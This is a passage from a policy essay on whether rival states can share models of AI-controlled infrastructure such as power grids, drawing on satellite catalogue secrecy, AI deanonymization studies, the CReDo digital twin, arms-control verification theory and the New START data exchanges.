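Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. This *mosaic effect* can expose an excluded domain. Suppose the shared model includes every civilian customer and shows 60 megawatts flowing into a valley whose villages use 5. About 55 megawatts must then supply something the model omits. A new road on a public map and an advertisement for radar technicians might be enough to identify it.

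If the owner removed the whole valley from the model but left in the region's total, the rival could find the missing 55 megawatts by subtraction. The owner would have to remove or blur the total as well, and each removal leaves less information for the proof.

The public satellite catalogue shows what happens over many years to secrets kept by leaving military data out. The US military publishes it on the website Space-Track, which US Space Command says has more than 180,000 users from over 190 nations. The catalogue omits the orbits of some American military satellites. A public version, CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)*, listed 35,211 objects on 15 November 2026. It marked 818 of them, including 477 active satellites, as "restricted", presumably because their orbits are not public.

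Other countries can use radar to find satellites that the United States leaves out of its published catalogue. In June 2007, *French Say 'Non' to U.S. Disclosure of Secret Satellites* reported that France's Graves radar had detected 20 to 30 of them. American officials answered that anything not in the catalogue did not exist, and a French official said that some of the objects had solar arrays. France planned to offer to keep quiet about them if the United States stopped publishing the orbits of French military satellites. In 2016, SatNews' *Russia’s Report Reveals Location Of US Military Satellites In Free Space Database* relayed a Russian newspaper's report that Russia was planning its own free database. A state that leaves its forces out of a shared model likewise can't stop other countries from publishing what they know about those forces.

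Amateurs can also uncover details of classified systems by combining separate pieces of information. Scott Tilley, a Canadian who tracks satellites as a hobby, was resetting his equipment when he accidentally scanned a radio band reserved for signals sent up to satellites and found a signal coming down. NPR's *A classified network of SpaceX satellites is emitting a mysterious signal* (2025) reports that he compared his recording with a catalogue of positions observed by other amateurs and found that it matched Starshield, a classified American network. Neither source alone showed that Starshield was transmitting in that band. He has since detected signals from 170 of the satellites. By June 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Starshield Statistics* listed 232 in orbit, launch by launch.

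The Space Review's *Time for common sense with the satellite catalog* argues that blank entries mostly draw attention to the satellites. It accepts that some secrecy is still useful, because observers may need a few days to find a low-flying reconnaissance satellite after it changes orbit. Omission therefore no longer hides the satellites' existence or usual orbits, but it can temporarily hide their current ones.

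Leaving orbits out of the public catalogue also makes people less safe. In November 2015, part of an American rocket whose orbit was not public fell on south-eastern Spain. The Space Review says that people on the ground get no proper warning in such cases. Collision risks calculated from the public catalogue also leave out objects whose orbits are missing.

### AI systems and scattered public data

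Assembling a mosaic used to take skilled people many hours. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the names and employers of 30 researchers who had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the best models, the agent found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15 in 18 minutes, all correct. Researchers leave unusually rich public records, so most people would be harder targets.

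Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could work out who had written a set of online posts. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the identifying details. The agents correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who want to stay anonymous would be harder to identify because they are more careful. Lermen and colleagues think the agents use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a much lower cost.

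Both experiments involved finding people, and a hidden military site may leave fewer traces than a person does. Intelligence agencies already have skilled investigators, but cheap agents would let them examine every substation in a country instead of a few likely ones.

Public data is rich enough to build useful models of power grids. The United States restricts access to detailed grid models, but Britto, Spina and colleagues (2026), in *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data*, built working models of the grids in all 48 contiguous states from public sources. They combined power lines and substations from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, with official statistics on power plants and demand, and used census figures to help estimate where people use the power. Under the strictest settings, 42 of the 48 models could meet peak demand. In Europe, *Modelling the High-Voltage Grid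 Using Open Data for Europe and Beyond* (2024) found that OpenStreetMap's coverage of the high-voltage grid was high or even close to complete.

These models are approximations. Britto and colleagues were not trying to recover the real operational grid, and they estimated the electrical properties of lines from standard tables. Between 15% and 30% of American lines on the map have no recorded voltage, and a secret buried line would not be on the map at all. But a public model can make an excluded line easier to find. If the model predicts that a town will lose power after a certain fault, and a certificate guarantees that it won't, the rival may conclude that the town has a hidden supply.

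Before sharing a model with a gap in it, the owner could therefore test whether an AI agent can fill the gap using the model and any public data the agent can find. If the agent failed, that would be weak evidence that the model is safe to share, since the rival also has spies and may have a better agent.

### What British companies share with each other

CReDo, the Climate Resilience Demonstrator, is a British *digital twin*, a computer model that represents a real system using data about it. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDO Overview report* describes its first phase, which ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and combined data from Anglian Water, the telecoms company BT and the electricity company UK Power Networks. The model showed how a flood that disabled one company's equipment could cause failures in the others' networks. No company or regulator could have seen this from its own data.

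The three companies were not rivals, but they still encrypted their data and sent the key separately, according to Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo show-and-tell webinar, Q&A and technical reports*. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), a public research body, kept the data in one agreed store and let as few staff as possible use it. The store was part of DAFNI, an infrastructure research platform that acted as a trusted third party and was to destroy the data at the end. DAFNI warns that a leak of such data could affect national security.

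The project withheld the real data from the public and used invented data in its public demonstration, so outsiders could study the method but couldn't check its results for a real substation.

Secrecy also took time and legal work. The team first planned a separate licence for each organisation that would use the data, but Digital Twin Hub's *What have we learned?* says this would have been too burdensome for companies taking part voluntarily. The three companies issued one joint licence instead, and STFC took on liability for unauthorised access. The team lacked the time and money to consider a data trust, an independent body that looks after data for its owners. Two rival states would have no court to enforce liability like STFC's.

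The first phase also left out gas and transport, for reasons of scope rather than secrecy, but a gap weakens a model whatever the reason for it. Matt Webb of UK Power Networks gave the example of a fire at Kingsway in central London, which severely damaged the telecoms, electricity, gas and water networks because their equipment shared a system of tunnels. A model without the gas network would have left out part of that damage.

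CReDo also used something like a boundary promise. Digital Twin Hub's *Conceptually expanding and testing future expert elicitation methodologies* explains that the team asked the companies how likely each asset was to fail in a given flood. The model could then use each company's estimate without full details of how the equipment worked. A company had little reason to lie, because a false figure would have spoiled its own flood planning, but a rival state might gain from lying.

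In CReDo's second phase, companies could keep their data on their own secure systems while CReDo used the relevant parts and returned its findings, according to Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo phase 2*. A more recent version for energy companies runs on DAFNI with separate hardware and stricter security. According to DAFNI, this version does not yet use live data, so it can support long-term planning but can't show operators the state of the networks during a flood.

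Even with these protections, too few companies take part in CReDo. Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation agency that supports the project, says barriers to sharing data securely are holding back digital twins like it. Richard Buckingham, who manages climate change work at Anglian Water, says CReDo needs more infrastructure owners to join if it is to reach its full potential.

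## When two rivals would accept the remaining cost

Every way of limiting disclosure leaves some secrecy cost, even if the states omit their armed forces from the model or share only a verdict. Two rivals will accept that cost only if each values trusted certificates more than the secrets it gives up.

### A simple decision model

Let $x$ be the amount of detail that the two states agree to share about their world models. State $i$ gains $G_i(x)$ from certificates that both sides trust, because it can rely on its rival's AI system and its rival has less reason to fear its own. It also pays a secrecy cost $C_i(x)$. Both amounts rise with $x$, and agreement requires a level of detail at which

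$$G_1(x) > C_1(x) \quad\text{and}\quad G_2(x) > C_2(x).$$

The gain from sharing probably levels off, since further detail adds little once a rival is convinced, but the harm from lost secrecy may keep growing because each state will share its most damaging secrets last.

Suppose an AI controls only the cable joining two countries' grids. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars over the life of the agreement.

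| Detail shared | Owner's gain − cost | Rival's gain − cost | Who would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 4 = −2 | Neither |
| Ranges | 50 − 20 = +30 | 40 − 30 = +10 | Both |
| Regional totals | 70 − 60 = +10 | 60 − 80 = −20 | Owner |
| Full model | 80 − 200 = −120 | 70 − 250 = −180 | Neither |

The states can agree to share ranges. But if AI systems run both national grids and the owner has caught the rival lying before, ranges that the owner can't check do little to reassure it.

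| Detail shared | Owner's gain − cost | Rival's gain − cost | Who would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 4 = −2 | Neither |
| Ranges | 10 − 30 = −20 | 45 − 40 = +5 | Rival |
| Regional totals | 100 − 90 = +10 | 70 − 120 = −50 | Owner |
| Full model | 120 − 400 = −280 | 90 − 500 = −410 | Neither |

Each state would accept some level of detail in the shared model, but no level is acceptable to both. A payment from one to the other wouldn't help, because at every level their combined losses are larger than their combined gains.

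A partial-disclosure scheme can make sharing acceptable to a state that would otherwise refuse. Suppose the states share ranges and also let each other's computers check the full models in rooms that both sides guard. The owner's gain rises from 10 to 60 and its cost from 30 to 40, since information might leak from the room. The rival's gain rises from 45 to 65 and its cost from 40 to 55. The owner now comes out ahead by 20 and the rival by 10, so both would accept.

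The scheme works because it adds more to the gain than to the cost. Better technology doesn't always do this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve both espionage and the monitoring of an agreement. Where verification tools don't yet exist, states may have to accept more intrusion, and Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections can often be used in their place.

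Nobody can measure these gains and costs precisely, and they change with events. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 2001 attacks as evidence that a great enough threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly. A near-disaster with AI might similarly raise both states' gains. Without one, ARIA's 2026 judgement that timely international consensus had become less likely seems reasonable.

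### Monitoring that exposes a state to attack

Arms control poses a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are often the obstacle to a deal because they reveal more than compliance. Rivals should usually prefer a deal, they reason, because it would preserve the balance of power at a lower cost than arming. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why deals are rare, since a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

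In their game-theoretic model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches for it. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. It has to be at least $\tau_{\min}$, or the first state will be tempted to cheat. It also can't exceed $\tau_{\max}$, the point beyond which the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the states can't monitor each other well enough from outside, a deal is possible only when

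$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}.$$

If inspections need a 70% chance of catching cheating to deter it, but any with more than a 50% chance would make an attack attractive, no deal works. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this danger, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

They test the theory on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq, the security office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him. Inspectors had to examine the office to confirm that the programmes had ended, but what they learned could have helped the American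 campaign to overthrow him. Many American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, which it no longer had.

Negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 show how partial disclosure can save a deal. The United States first proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised that it couldn't safely accept such inspections itself. American negotiators later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Some violations could still go undetected under the treaty, but both sides thought they would catch enough.

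The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the problem is clearly not rare. It is harder to show that the problem was decisive. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had posed no danger to the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened, but nobody can test this.

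The theory implies that the secrecy lost by sharing a world model can make a state reluctant to sign an agreement and can also undermine the agreement after it is signed. If the rival learns from the model how to win a war with few losses, it may no longer want to keep the agreement.

### Private information as a cause of war

Secrecy has its own dangers, because it can keep rivals from knowing their real chances in a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would do better to settle beforehand. In one example, two states dispute \$100, and a war would cost each of them \$20. If each is certain of winning, each expects to gain \$80 by fighting, and no division of \$100 can give both that much. If they knew their chances were equal, each would expect only \$30 from fighting, and both would do better to split the money peacefully at \$50 each.

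States can have such conflicting expectations because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't. In principle, both could gain by sharing that information. But each wants good terms in a settlement, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and to doubt the other's claims. They may also fear that revealing a capability would help the enemy counter it.

Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, partly because Japan knew how much its army had improved. The Japanese could not simply tell the Russians this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining their plan for winning would have made it less likely to work.

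The two theories disagree about whether a disclosure can benefit the state that makes it. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never reveals anything that helps the monitored state, because the state would already have revealed any helpful fact it could. Fearon's example suggests that a state may want to reveal its strength but be unable to do so convincingly. Zero-knowledge proofs or a trusted inspection might make a claim of strength credible without revealing the details. A certificate could then deter a rival that underestimates its opponent, which would be a benefit beyond AI safety.

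Coe and Vaynman's argument fits secrets that tell a rival how to attack, such as the route of a buried power line, a gap in radar coverage, or the dates when a backup is out of service. Fearon's argument fits facts about overall strength or resolve that are difficult to exploit, such as a grid's ability to survive the loss of any one substation, the ability of some of a state's missiles to survive a first strike, or the state's willingness to fight over a particular strait. Both kinds of fact often concern the same system. The claim that the grid's AI contains at least 92% of faults reveals strength, while the route of the buried power line shows an attacker how to remove that strength.

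If a state is weaker than its rival believes, it has little to gain from either kind of disclosure. Revealing the truth might make war less likely by correcting the rival's expectations, but the state would probably have to accept worse terms.

### The weaker state and the more open one

The same rules can expose one state to much more harm than another. A weaker state often relies on concealment because it has little to spare. If it has 20 mobile missile launchers and its world model reveals where 15 of them are hidden, a rival could destroy most of its force. A state with 400 launchers would lose less than 4% of its force if 15 were destroyed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the end of New START, reports that China still refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China's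 argument is about size, but secrecy is also more valuable to a state with a smaller arsenal.

An open society has less left to hide. Its press reports on the economy and the armed forces, and civilian companies own many of the places inspectors would want to visit. If a closed state already knows 80% of what its open rival would disclose, but the open state knows only 20% of what the closed state would disclose, an otherwise equal exchange reveals four times as much new information about the closed state. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States considered its openness a disadvantage during the Cold War and therefore favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

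The open state also learns more from the exchange, so it may be able to compensate the closed one, for example with trade concessions or by disclosing more itself. But the open state's government would then have to explain to its public why it accepted an unequal agreement.

### Secrets can't be taken back

A state pays much of its secrecy cost at the start, but it benefits from the certificate only while the agreement lasts. Suppose it gives up secrets worth \$200 million and gains \$60 million at the start of each year. If the agreement has a probability $q$ of collapsing each year, it lasts $1/q$ years on average, so the exchange is worthwhile only if

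$$\frac{60}{q} > 200.$$

The state should accept if the yearly risk of collapse is 25%, which gives an expected gain of \$240 million, but refuse if the risk is 40%, which lowers the expected gain to \$150 million. The risk may rise once the exchange is complete, because the rival can then leave the agreement and keep the secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this difficulty. In the model, a monitored state can shut inspectors out again and recover its earlier military position. That is roughly right for mobile missiles but wrong for a buried line that will stay in use for 30 years.

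The states could reduce the risk by disclosing in stages, as in the scheme for North Korea's nuclear declaration, and by starting with facts that will soon be out of date. But a certificate may depend on a lasting secret from the beginning, and the state would then have to disclose that secret before knowing whether the agreement will survive.

### The New START data exchanges

New START shows that rivals can share a great deal about their most dangerous weapons. It came into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes a database of the numbers, types and locations of weapons covered by the treaty. ThePrint reported that the two countries updated it twice a year with the number of missiles, bombers and warheads at each declared base.

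The treaty and its protocol set different rules for different kinds of information:

| Information | What the treaty allowed |
|---|---|
| Total numbers of deployed weapons | Both countries received them and could publish them |
| Numbers at each base | Both received them; each could publish its own |
| Coordinates, site diagrams and the identifying number of each missile | Both received them, but neither could publish them without the other's agreement |
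| Warheads on a missile chosen for inspection | Inspectors could count them, but the host could cover them to hide their design |
| Targets, war plans and the positions of submarines at sea | Neither had to disclose them |

By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, in a speech that accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and asked how it could now expect to inspect them. Whatever his other motives, the complaint fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since a visit to a base is more threatening when that base is under attack.

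The United States offered to continue the data exchange, but Russia declined, and in March the Americans stopped too, according to Fortune (2023). The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each country could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly reliably by its own means, but that confidence about the number of deployed warheads would fade. The following year, American officials could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number.

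In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they receive less information. The planners are much like a verifier that has to allow for every possibility, but their caution may lead to more weapons rather than a failed certificate.

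For twelve years, the two countries shared data at a level of detail both could accept, including information they kept from everyone else. But unlike a world model, a list of missiles and bases doesn't predict the effects of an attack. Satellites had already shown each side most of the fixed sites, and each could check much of the list for itself. A world model could include things a rival can't see from space, such as buried power lines. When the exchange ended, it hadn't given either country a lasting guide to the other's weaknesses.

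### A missile-warning centre that never opened

The Joint Data Exchange Center shows that a low secrecy cost isn't enough. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and exchange warnings of missile launches. If one country's system gave a false alarm, the other's data could help correct it.

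Under the memorandum of agreement, each country would share processed facts, such as the time and general area of a launch and the missile's class and direction, but not the raw readings from its satellites and radars. A country could still reveal something about its sensors, for instance by failing to report a launch that the other had seen. But most of the shared information would lose its military value within the hour.

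The two governments had already tried the idea over the new year of 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the date change caused computers to give false warnings. But the permanent centre stalled over who would pay taxes on its equipment and who would be liable for accidents, and relations between the countries then worsened. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project, but the centre never opened.

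In the decision model, both countries probably had more to gain than to lose. The obstacles were legal terms, bureaucratic effort and political attention, which the model leaves out. An agreement on world models would need far more of all three. The centre would also have been much easier to accept than a shared world model. It would have reported events that had just happened, whereas a world model describes how systems will behave for years. Each country would also have kept its own warning system, so neither would have had to rely on the other's data.

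### What AI safety work rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers what rivals could work on together with less risk. It examines four dangers: cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

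They judge that rivals can more easily cooperate on researching verification methods and drafting shared protocols than on sharing infrastructure or jointly evaluating AI systems. Verification methods often confirm facts that both sides already claim to know, and protocols mostly write down existing knowledge. Shared computers, by contrast, can be used for many harmful purposes, and a joint test of an AI's hacking ability may reveal what each state knows about hacking. The team relied on its own judgment of the risks and did not try to measure the benefits. The risks also vary within each area. Testing an AI for false or biased answers, for instance, reveals few secrets.

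The paper also gives an example that closely resembles sharing a world model. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate the danger that AI hackers pose to it. A joint project would then require disclosing those details to the rival, which many governments would refuse to do.

Two rivals could develop the tools for certification together while keeping their completed world models separate, because the certificate checker, the specification language and the rules for making commitments contain no facts about either country's grid. To guard against planted flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds one.

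There is a precedent for sharing a safety tool while protecting the secrets around it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to misuse, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.
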